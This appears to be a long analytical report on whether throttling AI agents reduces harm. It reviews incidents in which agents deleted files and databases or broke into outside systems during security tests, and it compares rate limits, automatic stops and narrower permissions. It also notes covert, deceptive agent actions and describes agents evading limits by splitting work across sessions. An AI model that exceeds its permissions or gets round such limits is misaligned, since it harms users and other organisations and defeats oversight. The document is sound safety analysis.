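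Yue's agent and the security tests fit the other pattern, a long run in which the harm built up over many actions. Speed can matter a great deal here, but only if something ends the run after a certain time. Yue's agent ran until she reached the computer, and Mythos 5 ran until the test's time limit. When nobody was watching and there was no time limit, the agents in the security tests did their damage slowly enough for any supervisor to follow.

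Which group the deleted project files belong to depends on whether a limit counts commands or the changes those commands cause. Microsoft's limit on account deletions counts changes.

A slower agent would clearly have helped in only one or two of these eight cases. These are cases that happened to become public in some detail, so they don't show how often throttles would help across all incidents.

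### The television series that no agent deleted

The table omits one widely reported case. On October 14, 2026, the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that an AI agent had deleted the finished edit of a reality series, *The Challenge Sverige*, weeks before its premiere. The newspaper's unnamed sources said that the production company, Mastiff, had given the agent access to its server. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show* (Gil, 2026) relayed the report the next day.

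The broadcaster, TV4, investigated and found that a person had deleted the series and that no AI was involved. A backup had also failed. The raw footage survived, so editors could recut the series, but the premiere moved to 2027 (Priestley, 2026, *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*).

The loss looked just like an agent incident, with one deletion, no working backup and months of delay. People have made this kind of mistake for as long as they have had servers. A collection of agent incidents can't show that agents make it more often, because that would require a comparison with human error rates.

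### Attackers who choose their own speed

The incidents described so far were accidents, at least from the user's point of view, but attackers have also used agents deliberately. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that it had detected and disrupted a spying campaign in which attackers used its models to run much of the operation (*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, 2025). More recently, Google's investigators described attackers who used a group of AI agents to compromise thousands of passwords and other credentials in under six hours, with much of the work done without a human operator (SiliconANGLE, *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials*, 2026).

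Nobody can expect attackers to slow down their own agents, because they intend the harm and a faster agent serves them better. Only someone else can impose a limit, such as the model's provider or the organisation under attack. As in other incidents, the harm also depends on how long the defender takes to stop the agent.

These cases therefore give some evidence about how fast defenders need to be, but very little about whether a business should throttle its own agents. Grouping them with accidents would also make fast agents look more dangerous than they are when their users mean no harm.

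### Larger collections of cases

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that gathers news reports about AI. It classes an event as an *incident* if harm occurred and as a *hazard* if harm was only possible. AI writes the monitor's summaries, and each one carries a notice that it doesn't represent the OECD's official views.

The incident summaries need checking. The PocketOS entry lists "significant data loss" but leaves out the recovery. Meta's security test appears to have two entries. The OECD's *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) reports no damage, while the OECD's *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) reports changes to the other company's systems. A count of entries would include this test twice, and its severity rating would depend on which entry was used.

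Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* collects 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. This restriction is useful because it excludes deliberate misuse. But Cyera sells security products for AI agents, so it benefits if potential customers find the cases alarming. The collection was also designed to include only failures.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that works on extreme risks, counted 698 cases between October 2025 and March 2026 in which an AI agent or chatbot took covert, deceptive or unrequested actions (Chandler, *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*). Cases were counted for the behaviour involved, whatever damage they caused. The count could in principle include an agent that corrected a spelling mistake without being asked, and it might leave out one that destroyed a database by following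 a badly worded instruction.

Chandler cites the count as evidence that AI scheming has increased. But more people were also using agents, and more of them knew that such stories attract attention, so the count could have risen even if each agent had become better behaved.

### Why the cases don't give an exponent

To estimate how harm grows with speed, researchers need to know how often agents work at each speed without causing harm, and none of the incident collections includes that information. If a collection lists 50 fast agents and 10 slow ones, the fast ones may be more dangerous, or there may just be five times as many of them in use.

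Anthropic's first review for break-ins covered 141,006 test runs and found six that had entered other organisations' systems, or about one in 23,500. That review had missed some transcripts, and Anthropic found a seventh run among them in August. It then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe, which gives a rate of about one in 69 million. If we count only the 9.2 million transcripts that the first stage of the wider search flagged for closer review, the rate is about one in 1.3 million. The highest of these rates is nearly 3,000 times the lowest because each divides almost the same few incidents by a different number of runs or transcripts. None of the rates separates fast runs from slow ones.

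Selective reporting can also make slow agents look safer than they are. In the basic model's example, an incident costs $6,000 at one action a second and $60,000 at ten. If newspapers covered only losses above $10,000, they would report the fast agent's incidents and none of the slow agent's, and a reader might conclude that slow agents never fail.

The press also favours incidents that happen quickly. The PocketOS incident became famous partly because it took nine seconds, although customers suffered for 30 hours. Slow incidents can remain hidden for months, as the break-ins during Anthropic's tests did. Those break-ins might never have come to light if OpenAI's disclosure hadn't prompted Anthropic to look. An agent that quietly enters wrong figures in a spreadsheet may never make the news.

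Even the cases with known speeds are hard to compare. The agent that deleted the project files worked thousands of times faster than the ones in Anthropic's tests, but its task, machine and access were also different. There is also no common unit for comparing the damage from a developer's lost files with the damage from a company's stolen user records. A growth exponent fitted to two such cases could take almost any value, depending on the dollar amount assigned to each loss.

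### The data that would settle it

Companies that run agents already log many of their actions, so they could collect much better evidence fairly cheaply. For each run, including the uneventful ones, they would need to record:

- how many consequential actions each agent took per second, and how many agents were running
- when the first harmful action happened, when someone noticed, and when the harm actually stopped
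- how many changes were harmful, how many of those people managed to undo, and what the rest cost
- what the agent had permission to reach, and how much of that it normally used

Such logs would still mislead if companies ran their fastest agents on their safest jobs. To avoid this, a company could assign speeds at random to similar tasks. It would need roughly 65 incidents at each speed to tell whether doubling an agent's speed doubles the harm per task or leaves it unchanged, if the standard deviation of losses is about equal to their average and the company accepts the usual statistical error rates. If one session in 10,000 goes wrong, that means about 650,000 sessions at each speed. The company would need more sessions if a few losses were enormous, and far fewer if it compared speeds that differed tenfold rather than twofold.

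A large AI developer could manage this, but most of its customers couldn't. They could instead plant a fault in an agent that works on a copy of their systems, set the agent's speed at random, and time how long the staff on duty take to stop it. Because every trial produces an incident, dozens might be enough. The trials would measure the stop time at different speeds, which is missing from nearly every incident in the table. They wouldn't show how often real faults begin, and staff who expect a drill may watch more closely than usual.

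## Ways to slow an agent, and how well they have worked

A slower agent would have made little difference in several of those incidents, but a throttle can also cap the number of actions an agent takes. If a cap had stopped Claude Code after 500 deletions, the developer who lost 48,218 files would have kept about 99% of them, even with nobody watching.

### Five kinds of throttle

In the basic model, harm per second is p × N × b × T × r². Each kind of throttle changes a different part of this formula.

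| What the throttle limits | Example | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Actions per minute | At most 60 changes a minute | Lowers r |
| Copies running at once | At most 16 agents | Lowers N |
| Total actions or spending per task | At most 500 deletions | Puts a ceiling on r × T, or on the total loss (S) |
| Time before an irreversible action takes effect | A one-hour hold on payments | Subtracts the waiting time from T |
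| Systems that get a new version first | 1% of agents for the first day | Lowers the number of copies (N) that a shared fault can reach before someone stops it |

A waiting period helps because people can still cancel the most recent actions. If the wait lasts W seconds, the harm from an incident is b × r × (T − W), or zero if W is at least T. Suppose an agent sends one wrong payment a second for ten minutes, 600 in total. Halving its speed would prevent 300 of them. If whoever stops the agent also cancels the payments still waiting, holding every payment for eight minutes would prevent 480, and holding them for ten minutes would prevent all 600.

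Staged release can save even more when many copies share a fault. Suppose a company updates 1,000 agents, and a fault in the update makes each one do $100 of damage an hour. Staff take two hours to notice the fault and withdraw the update. Updating every agent at once would cause $200,000 of damage. Updating ten agents first and waiting three hours before updating the rest would limit the damage to $2,000.

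This works well for a fault that appears immediately, like the one in CrowdStrike's update, but a rare fault can easily get through. If a fault appears once in every 1,000 hours of agent work, ten agents have only a 3% chance of revealing it in three hours and would need 12 or 13 days for a 95% chance. After the full release, the same fault would appear about once an hour.

### The token bucket

Engineers often limit the rate of actions with a *token bucket*, which allows short bursts but not sustained speed. (These tokens are permits to act, unrelated to language models' tokens.) It works like this:

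- The bucket starts full, with 60 tokens for example.
- The system adds one token a second, unless the bucket is already full.
- Each action uses up one token.
- When the bucket is empty, the agent has to wait for the next token.

Suppose an agent with a full bucket starts making ten wrong deletions a second. It uses ten tokens a second and gets one back, so the bucket is empty after about seven seconds. After that, it can make only one deletion a second. In ten minutes it makes 660 deletions instead of 6,000. At $10 per deletion, the damage falls from $60,000 to $6,600.

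An agent can take at most B + f × T actions in T seconds, where B is the size of the bucket and f is the number of tokens added each second. If someone stops the agent within five seconds, this bucket makes no difference, because the agent still has tokens left. A smaller bucket would reduce the damage from short incidents, while a slower refill mainly reduces the damage from long ones. However, a small bucket also delays harmless bursts, such as renaming 50 files at once.

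### Charging more for bigger actions

A token bucket that deducts one token per command would not have stopped PocketOS's agent from deleting the company's database, because the deletion was a single call. Some commercial limits count in the same way. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a gateway that can route companies' agents' calls to tools and models. According to AWS's *Configure rate limits for AI traffic on AgentCore gateway*, a request counts as one unit whether it takes 50 milliseconds or 90 seconds.

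The obvious remedy is to base the number of tokens an action uses on the damage it could do. If deleting one file uses one token, a command that deletes 48,218 files uses 48,218. A bucket with a capacity of 60 can never hold enough, so the command has to wait for a person's approval.

Tokens can also stand for dollars. With a bucket that holds $600 and refills at $1 a second, an agent can put at most $1,200 at risk in ten minutes. If each command is priced correctly, this limit holds however fast the agent works (r) and however much each command does (b).

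It is difficult to decide how much each action should count against an agent's limit. A database can count the records a command would delete before running it, but it is hard to tell what a script the agent has just written will do. Counting changes where they happen, in the file system or the database, is safer than guessing from the command. Even an exact count can mislead, because a deleted file may be worthless or may be the only copy of a contract.

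### Slowing computer worms

The best-tested throttle was designed for computer worms. Williamson proposed it in *Throttling Viruses* in 2002, having noticed that an infected machine tries to contact as many different machines as possible, while a healthy one contacts new machines slowly and mostly returns to recent ones.

Twycross and Williamson built a working version of the throttle, described in *Implementing and testing a virus throttle* (2003). It allows unlimited connections to the last five machines contacted. Attempts to reach any other machine join a queue, which releases one a second. If the queue reaches 100, the throttle blocks all further connection attempts.

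| Program | Connection attempts a second | Time until the throttle stopped it | Connections that got through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test worm | 20 | 5.44 s | 5 |
| Test worm | 100 | 0.91 s | 1 |
| Test worm | 200 | 0.02 s | 0 |
| Nimda, a real worm | 120 | 0.25 s | 1 |
| Slammer | 850 | 0.02 s | 0 |

The faster test worms reached fewer machines because they filled the queue and triggered the automatic stop sooner, so most of the benefit came from the stop rather than the delay. A worm that made two attempts a second would take about 100 seconds to fill the queue, getting about 100 connections through in that time, and one that made a single attempt a second would never fill it.

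Twycross and Williamson also released the Nimda worm on a network of 16 machines. Without throttles, it infected all of them in just over 20 minutes. Throttling a quarter or half of the machines made little difference to that time but cut the worm's traffic. With three quarters throttled, Nimda infected only about half the machines in 20 minutes and hadn't reached all 16 after 70 minutes. With every machine throttled, it didn't spread.

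The throttle protects other machines, because it stops a worm from spreading to them but doesn't prevent the original infection. Similarly, a company that limits how fast its agents can email strangers mostly protects the strangers, so it may have little incentive to set a limit.

The throttle seems to have barely affected ordinary work. Researchers who ran it on their own computers reported no problems. In simulations using traffic from Hewlett-Packard's internal network, it delayed only a minority of connections and never misidentified normal use as a worm. These results were preliminary, but by the time the paper was published, a larger trial had also found no noticeable slowdown. Williamson designed a similar throttle for email, where viruses also send far more messages and reach far more new addresses than people do.

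Later research found that a throttle's accuracy depends heavily on what it counts. *Empirical Analysis of Rate Limiting Mechanisms* (Wong, Bielski and colleagues, 2006) compared several designs on real traffic and recorded attacks. Throttles based on the domain name system (DNS), the internet's address book, made substantially fewer errors than the others. People usually reach a machine by its name, so their computer looks up the address first, whereas many worms pick numerical addresses at random and skip the lookup. DNS-based throttles use this difference, as well as speed, to distinguish worms from people.

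### WhatsApp's limits on forwarding

The messaging app WhatsApp has limited forwarding to slow the spread of false rumours between people. Users could once forward a message to 256 chats at a time. WhatsApp later lowered the limit to 20 and then to five.

Melo, Vieira and colleagues (2019), in *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?*, simulated these limits on networks of real public groups that discussed politics, including 5,839 groups in India and 414 in Brazil. Each simulated user who saw a rumour had some chance of forwarding it to as many groups as the limit allowed. The limits slowed the rumour about tenfold. The paper's conclusions, which compare a limit of five with the original 256, put the slowdown at up to a hundredfold. But a highly viral rumour still reached everyone in the connected network.

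A delay is more useful if rumours die out by themselves. In the simulations with a limit of five, a rumour that circulated for 100 steps reached more than half of users, and one that circulated for 150 reached nearly all. In the real data, about 80% of images circulated for two days or less, so even a short delay could keep many of them from spreading far. Someone has to use the delay to stop the rest. Melo and colleagues suggest identifying a rumour after about 50 steps, when many users have seen it but few have passed it on, and then turning off forwarding for it.

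In April 2020, WhatsApp tightened the limit from five chats to one for messages that users had already forwarded many times. MIT Technology Review's *WhatsApp is limiting message forwarding to combat coronavirus misinformation* (2020) describes the aim as giving the truth time to catch up. The branching ratio shows why the lower limit might do more than add a delay. Suppose each chat is a group of 100 people who haven't seen the message:

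| Share of readers who forward it | Branching ratio with five chats | Branching ratio with one chat |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 in 50 | 10 | 2 |

The one-chat limit stops the first message from spreading widely, while the five-chat limit only slows it. Neither limit stops the second message.

WhatsApp's own figures fit this pattern. An earlier five-chat limit reduced forwarding by 25% worldwide, according to Gadgets 360. Two weeks after introducing the one-chat limit, WhatsApp reported 70% fewer highly forwarded messages, according to The Next Web's *WhatsApp sees 70% drop in ‘viral message’ forwards after applying limits* (2020).

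The drop in misinformation was probably smaller than 70%. Users could still copy a message and paste it into as many chats as they liked, and WhatsApp's count of forwards would presumably miss those copies. The 70% figure also includes true messages and doesn't measure how many people believed the false ones.

### When harmful actions stand out

The worm throttle worked because worms contacted new machines much faster than people did. An ordinary office computer in 2003 almost never needed to contact 100 new machines a second, so a limit could block a worm without disrupting the user.

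Harmful agents are harder to separate from useful ones by speed, because useful agents are fast too. An agent moving a large program to a new language may correctly delete thousands of old files in a minute. A limit strict enough to stop a mistaken deletion of that size would also stop the correct one. Harmful agents can also be slow. The models that broke into real companies during Anthropic's tests worked so slowly that a general speed limit would have had to be extremely low to affect them.

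The worm throttle limited only connections to unfamiliar machines, and a similar approach may work better for agents. An agent could edit files in its own project freely but have a strict limit on how many new systems, customers or email addresses it contacts. Such a limit would probably have caught the model that scanned thousands of possible targets during Anthropic's tests, even though the model was slow.

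A company could use its own records to set limits on how often an agent acts. If an agent that handles refunds normally issues about 20 a day, a request for its hundredth refund of the morning is a good reason to stop it. Such a limit would not catch an agent that issues 20 wrong refunds a day.

### What agent platforms offer in 2026

GitHub, a site where developers store and share code, can start an agent automatically after an event in a project, such as a bug report. According to GitHub's *Rate Limiting Controls*, these agents can only read. To change anything, an agent submits a request, which a separate program checks and carries out. By default, the agent's run ends after 20 minutes, which limits T, and each AI engine runs one agent job at a time, which limits N.

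GitHub's *Safe Outputs* lists a separate limit for each type of change. In each run, an agent can by default merge one pull request, add labels five times and close ten pull requests. These limits roughly weight actions by their possible damage, though merging a huge change counts the same as merging a tiny one. Developers can also run some actions in a staged mode, which previews them without carrying them out.

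GitHub also limits how many other agents an agent can start. The default limit is one, so each generation contains at most one agent, whereas if every agent started three more, the tenth generation would contain 59,049. The default limit for starting other workflows is less clear, since *Rate Limiting Controls* gives it as one and *Safe Outputs* as three. If it is three, workflows could multiply as quickly as the agents in that example.

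Agents must also be started at least ten seconds apart. This spreads out the load, but ten seconds is seldom long enough for a person to work out that something is wrong.

On Amazon's gateway, customers can limit requests, model tokens and open connections, and can set different limits for different users and tools (*Rate limit metrics*, from AWS). Setting a limit to zero blocks a user entirely, but the change can take up to 30 seconds. An agent that takes ten actions a second could take another 300 in that time. AWS's *Add rate limits to a gateway* warns customers not to rely on these limits alone for security. If the limiting service fails, the gateway lets requests through by default.

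In August 2026, Amazon added rules that depend on an agent's earlier actions. AWS's *Temporal policies* gives the example of allowing a sale of shares only if someone approved it within the past hour. A rule can also add up the value of an agent's purchases and block any purchase that would take the total over a budget. The total includes the requested purchase, so the rule can stop a single large purchase as well as a series of small ones. Amazon was still planning rules for coordinating several agents when InfoQ (2026) covered the release.

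Neither company's documentation reports any test of whether these limits reduce harm. The available measurements come from throttles on computer worms and WhatsApp, which restricted something much simpler than an agent's work.

Many of the limits are also meant to control costs. Microsoft describes the limits on its Azure Databricks gateway as a way to manage capacity and costs, and GitHub offers a hard budget for each run, measured in credits worth one cent each. Such a budget can stop an agent stuck in a loop, but it wouldn't have helped PocketOS, because a call that deletes a database costs almost nothing.

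### Retries and split work

A throttle can create extra load if agents keep repeating the requests it refuses. Suppose a group of agents sends ten new requests a second to a service that accepts one a second, and repeats every refused request a second later. The service receives ten requests in the first second, 19 in the next, and 541 in the sixtieth. It may then fail for everyone. Agents can avoid this by waiting longer after each refusal, or the throttle can hold requests in a queue, as the worm throttle did.

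Retries can also make harmless activity look harmful. The worm throttle counted each retry to the same machine as a new attempt, so an uninfected computer trying to reach a server that was down would fill the queue faster than its real activity justified.

An agent can also get around a limit by dividing the work. AWS's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action* describes an agent that places a series of orders, each just below the amount that needs approval. Amazon's new rules can catch this within one session, but the count restarts with each new session, and whoever sends the requests chooses the session's label. An agent that uses two sessions can therefore spend twice the budget.

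If a company limits each agent to one action a second but runs 100 of them, together they can take 100 actions a second. Under the basic model, the slow copies still do less damage than one agent working 100 times as fast if they fail independently, but they do as much if they share a fault. A limit on the database or payment account the agents use would cover all of them.

GitHub's daily limit on tokens also counts each user separately, according to GitHub's *Cost Management*. If ten people start the same workflow, it can use ten times the limit in a day. Some runs that other workflows start don't check the limit.

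### Limits that people remove

Microsoft put a limit much like the worm throttle into Windows XP in 2004. It restricted how many unfinished outgoing connections a computer could have at once and put the rest in a queue. Microsoft said, in a statement quoted in abc.se's *Nätverksproblem med Windows XP SP2*, that this would slow the spread of viruses and worms and wouldn't affect normal use.

Some users objected to the limit. By September 2004, Philip had explained how to remove what he saw as an attempt to "babysit users" in *Windows XP SP2 tcpip.sys connection limit patch* (2004). According to Microsoft's *How to enable the half-open TCP connections limit in Windows Vista* (2009), the second major update to Windows Vista turned the limit off by default, though users could turn it back on. Microsoft doesn't give a reason there, so the change isn't evidence that the limit had failed to slow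 worms.

Today's agent platforms make limits easy to remove. GitHub's daily token limit is off by default, and setting it to a negative number disables it. GitHub's limit on how often a person can start an agent exempts anyone with permission to change the project, unless the owner removes the exemption. The exemption is convenient for trusted developers, but they are probably the people who start agents most often.

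Other limits are too high by default to prevent much damage. AWS allows each account 1,000 calls a second by default on its service for running agents, which may protect Amazon's servers, and customers can ask for more. An agent working at that speed could make 600,000 calls in ten minutes, so the limit would do little to protect a customer's records.

### Harm that stays under the limit

A throttle that looks only at short periods can miss slow damage. Sekar, Xie and colleagues explain in *A Multi-Resolution Approach for Worm Detection and Containment* that a high limit misses slow worms, while a low one raises false alarms whenever an uninfected computer is busy for a few seconds.

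Sekar and colleagues applied several limits at once on how many machines a computer could contact, each over a different length of time. In a week of traffic from 1,133 computers in a university department, busy periods seldom lasted, so the number of machines a computer contacted in 500 seconds was much less than 50 times the number in ten seconds. A limit over the longer period could therefore allow far fewer contacts per second without disturbing normal use. In tests, the combined limits could detect worms several orders of magnitude slower than the fast worms of the time, with few false alarms.

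The same method would work for agents. Suppose an agent may delete up to 30 records in any minute and 200 in any day. It can still make a useful burst of 30 deletions. An agent that deletes one wrong record every two minutes never comes close to the per-minute limit, but it reaches the daily limit after six hours and 40 minutes. Without the daily limit, it would delete 720 records a day until someone noticed.

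The request limits on Amazon's gateway cover only seconds and minutes, so they would miss this agent. Amazon's history-based rules can look back up to 24 hours, long enough to catch it if it stays in one session. An agent that makes ten small mistakes a day for a year would stay within both kinds of limit, and only someone who checks its work would find the mistakes.

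## What slowing costs, compared with other safeguards

Throttles also delay useful work, because an agent spends nearly all of its time doing what its user wanted. To judge whether the delay is worthwhile, a company needs to know how much harm each hour of delay prevents.

### The break-even point

In the basic model, each action carries an expected harm of p × b × r × T, which is the chance that it starts an incident times the cost of that incident. Halving the agent's speed halves this, so it saves

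p × b × r × T ÷ 2

per action. Each action then takes 2 ÷ r seconds instead of 1 ÷ r, a delay of 1 ÷ r seconds. Dividing the saving by the delay, and multiplying by the 3,600 seconds in an hour, gives the harm prevented per hour of delay:

3,600 × p × b × T × r² ÷ 2

Halving the speed is worthwhile if an hour of delay costs less than this amount. The table uses the same inputs as before, with p at one in a million, b at $10 and T at 600 seconds.

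| Speed before halving | Harm prevented per hour of delay |
|---|---|
| 1 action a second | $10.80 |
| 3 actions a second | $97.20 |
| 10 actions a second | $1,080 |
| 30 actions a second | $9,720 |

The case for slowing an agent strengthens with the square of its speed, because a faster agent does more harm per action and halving its speed adds less time to each action. At ten actions a second, halving the speed adds only a tenth of a second per action.

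The break-even value is always half the harm the agent does in an hour at its current speed, so a company can use it without estimating p, b or T separately. In the first example, the agent did $400 of damage an hour, so slowing it was worthwhile only if an hour of delay cost less than $200.

The same reasoning gives a best speed. If a second of delay costs c dollars, harm and delay together cost p × b × T × r + c ÷ r per action, which is lowest when

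r = √(c ÷ (p × b × T))

If delay costs $60 an hour, the best speed is about 1.7 actions a second. At $240 an hour, it is about 3.3, so quadrupling the cost of delay only doubles the best speed.

All of this assumes that faults continue until someone stops them. Slowing an agent isn't worth any delay if the faults are isolated errors or single sweeping commands. The case for slowing an agent also weakens as agents become more reliable. If a new model made faults ten times rarer, a company could run it about three times as fast before halving its speed became as worthwhile as it was for the old model.

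### Stopping the agent sooner

Halving the stop time, T, also saves p × b × r × T ÷ 2 per action, without delaying normal work. An automatic stop that halves T is therefore better than halving the speed, as long as it works and costs less than the delay would.

Much of the time lost to an automatic stop is likely to come from false alarms. Suppose each one leaves the agent idle for five minutes until someone restarts it. Halving the agent's speed makes each hour of work take two hours, so the automatic stop would have to raise twelve false alarms per hour of work to waste as much time.

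An automatic stop can also miss things, but even a leaky one compares well. Anthropic's classifier missed 17% of the dangerous actions in its test. Suppose a check with the same miss rate stopped 83% of faults immediately and let the rest run for the usual ten minutes. It would cut expected harm by 83%. To achieve the same by slowing down, the agent would have to work at about a sixth of its speed, and a ten-minute task would take nearly an hour. (This assumes that the faults the check misses are no more expensive than the ones it catches, which an attacker would try to make false.)

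A company can both slow an agent and install an automatic stop, but each safeguard makes the other less valuable. If the stop cuts T from ten minutes to one, halving the speed of an agent that takes ten actions a second prevents $108 of harm per hour of delay instead of $1,080. Slowing the agent is then mainly useful against faults that don't trigger the stop but that a person eventually notices.

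### What people pay for speed

These figures are only useful alongside an estimate of what an hour of an agent's time is worth. AI companies now sell the same model at several speeds, so their prices give some idea of that value.

Standard use of Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. A fast mode runs up to 2.5 times as fast and costs twice as much. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists the same standard and fast prices for GPT-6.2 Astra, plus an "Ultrafast" tier at three times the standard price, rising to six times in March 2027. OpenAI also discounts background requests by 30% if the customer accepts a two-hour completion window and by 40% for an eight-hour window.

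Speed has become cheaper. Anthropic's first fast mode, launched on February 7, 2026, normally cost six times the standard rate (Willison, 2026). The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed* reports that it gave a 2.5-fold speed increase, which Anthropic now sells for double the standard rate.

Prices per token don't show what an hour costs, because the actual time saved depends on the task. The software company WorkOS ran one task four times at each of several speeds:

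| Service | Standard | Faster | Price of an hour saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's API | 1,544 s, $10.73 | 1,052 s, $20.36 | About $70 |
| Codex, OpenAI's coding tool | 2,230 s, $13.26 | 1,569 s, $29.84 | About $90 |

The faster services finished the task 1.4 to 1.5 times as fast, well short of the "up to 2.5x" that OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* advertises for one model. Four runs are too few for a precise estimate, and WorkOS calculated the costs from published prices rather than from actual bills. Still, anyone who willingly pays these prices must value an hour of the agent's time at roughly $70 or more.

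With the example inputs, halving the speed of an agent that takes about 2.6 actions a second prevents $70 of harm per hour of delay. Below that speed, such a customer is better off not slowing the agent. At ten actions a second, halving the speed prevents $1,080 of harm per hour of delay, more than ten times what either service charges for an hour.

Other customers hardly mind waiting. On a batch of requests that would normally cost $10, OpenAI takes off $3 for waiting up to two hours and $4 for waiting up to eight. The larger discount works out to as little as 50 cents per hour of waiting. For work like this, halving the speed would be worthwhile even at one action a second.

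Anthropic and OpenAI both recommend standard speed for much of the work that agents do unattended. Anthropic recommends it for long autonomous tasks, and OpenAI's *Fast mode FAQ* advises against running large data-processing jobs in fast mode because they often don't need it. This advice is fairly credible because it steers customers to a cheaper product, though OpenAI also wants to avoid sudden surges in traffic. Unfortunately, the agents that lose the least from being slowed are often the ones nobody is watching, and slowing them helps only if something ends the run after a fixed time.

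The price of fast mode also does not include the additional harm. In the basic example, going from one action per second to 2.5 shortens a 600-action task by six minutes and raises its expected harm from $3.60 to $9. That adds $54 of expected harm for each hour saved, on top of the model's price.

The cost of a delay depends heavily on what the user does while waiting. Transport planners commonly value an hour of business travel at the traveller's full wage and an hour of personal travel at about half that. If a developer whose time costs $100 an hour sits watching the agent, each hour of delay costs about $100. If the developer starts another task instead, the delay may cost very little.

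### Safeguards that leave speed alone

Restricting what an agent can do has some of the best measured effects. *Rebooting Microreboot* (Bindschaedler, 2026) tested agents that repair online services made of many small programs. Repairs can easily make things worse in these systems. In records from the Chinese company Alibaba, restarting one program typically affected eight services, and in the worst case 177.

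One group of agents had full command-line access. A second group could use only seven operations, such as restarting a program, diverting traffic or restoring earlier settings, and a small trusted program checked each request before carrying it out. A third group had the same restrictions and checks, but another agent also reviewed the plan.

| Agent's access | Simulated incidents with harm | Live tests with harm |
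|---|---|---|
| Full command-line access | 77 of 100 | 27 of 30 |
| Seven operations | 24 of 100 | 0 of 30 |
| Seven operations and a reviewing agent | 4 of 100 | 0 of 60 |

A repair counted as harmful if it made response times or error rates more than 10% worse for over 30 seconds. Limiting the operations prevented about two thirds of the simulated harm, and the reviewer prevented most of the rest.

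The real effect may be smaller. The agents ran on GPT-4, and a newer model would probably make fewer mistakes even with full access. Bindschaedler also tuned the simulation's model of harm to match how the agents behaved. The live tests don't have that problem, but they used two demonstration applications, and zero harmful repairs in 30 is consistent with a true rate as high as 12%.

The safeguards added only about 3 seconds. Services that restart by themselves in about 10 seconds took about 23 with an agent in charge, but about 10 of the extra 13 seconds went on diagnosis and planning, which any agent would have to do. The reviewing agent took 3.1 seconds, and checking and carrying out the plan took 0.1. The loss of flexibility is a larger drawback than the delay. The agent can't attempt a repair that needs anything beyond its seven permitted operations, and by default the system blocks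 anything irreversible until a person authorises it.

A throttle would have prevented little of this harm, because restarting the wrong program takes only one action.

Automated checks have also done well in tests. *PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) describes a separate program that checks each action before it happens and saves the current state before any destructive one. It blocked 277 of 280 harmful test actions and no harmless ones. However, Fokou designed both the system and the tests, and Anthropic's classifier did much worse on real cases in which Claude had overstepped. Harmful actions are probably easier to recognise when they look like attacks than when they look like part of the job.

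Human review takes much less time if people approve only the irreversible actions. If 0.8% of actions are irreversible, the rate Anthropic measured, a task of 600 actions would need about five approvals. At a minute each, those would take five minutes, compared with ten hours to approve everything. Five requests are also less likely to cause approval fatigue than 600. The saving depends on correctly labelling which actions are irreversible.

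Anthropic found that 80% of tool calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and that 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. If those safeguards work, a throttle adds less protection for these agents than the basic model suggests.

The table compares the main options.

| Safeguard | What it reduces | Main cost | What it misses |
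|---|---|---|---|
| Throttle on all actions | Damage before someone stops the agent | Delays all work | Single sweeping actions, and faults nobody notices until the job ends |
| Automatic stop | Stop time (T) | False alarms | Faults that look like normal work |
| Narrower permissions | Harm per faulty action (b) and stock at risk (S) | Engineering time, and some tasks become impossible | Mistakes in the systems the agent still needs |
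| Separate backups | Permanent loss of data | Storage, and regular tests that restoring works | Leaks, payments, and outages during the repair |
| Undo period | Harm from recent actions | Delays the held actions | Faults that people notice after the period ends |
| Approval for irreversible actions | Chance of irreversible harm | A few minutes of someone's time per task | Careless approvals and mislabelled actions |
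| Automated check before each action | Number of harmful actions that take effect | Computing, and up to a few seconds per check | Actions that seem to have the user's permission |
| Staged release | Copies (N) that a shared fault reaches | Later access to new versions | Rare faults |

### What developers say about the trade-offs

Lee, He and colleagues (2026), in *The Perils of Agency*, interviewed 35 IBM developers who had worked on the risks of their own agents. The developers mentioned these costs of making an agent safer:

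- 22 mentioned engineering work, including upkeep as new risks appear
- 12 mentioned agents that became less useful or less accurate
- 10 mentioned competition with other business priorities
- 9 mentioned time pressure
- 6 mentioned additional computing

These are counts of people who mentioned each drawback, so they don't show which drawback is largest. All 35 people also worked for one company. But the second item describes a real dilemma, because developers often made their agents safer by removing the freedom that had made them useful. One team replaced part of its agent with a fixed sequence of steps. Another developer said, "the more you limit these tools, the less valued [it] is".

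Only three developers used timeouts, while 14 checked whether actions had worked and nine restricted access to data and tools. Developers lacked reliable ways to measure whether any of these controls reduced harm, so a control's popularity is weak evidence that it works.

The interviews suggest that throttles take little engineering. A company can set a limit in minutes, but the limit delays work every day. Narrower permissions take more work to set up but cause much less delay later. If a throttle delays ten hours of work a week, at $70 an hour, and redesigning the agent's permissions would cost $20,000, the throttle is cheaper for the first 28 weeks. It may therefore be the better choice for a short project, or while engineers build something more precise.

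### Software teams that release quickly

Experience with software releases seems to count against slowing down. DORA, a research programme at Google Cloud, compares teams on *throughput*, or how quickly they deliver changes, and *instability*, or how often those changes fail or need urgent repair. It has generally found that teams with higher throughput also have lower instability. DORA (2026) describes high performers as having high throughput and low instability, and low performers as the reverse.

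A possible explanation, in terms of the agent model, is that frequent releases can lower both b and T. Teams that release often usually release small changes, which can do less damage. When something breaks, the team also has less code to search and can undo the change sooner.

A badly designed throttle could undo this benefit. If a company lets an agent release only one change a day, the agent or its users may pack a day's work into that change, which makes it harder to review and reverse. A limit on the size of each change would avoid this.

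These are correlations, and good testing may be what makes teams both fast and reliable. A team with poor tests might break things more often if it released faster.

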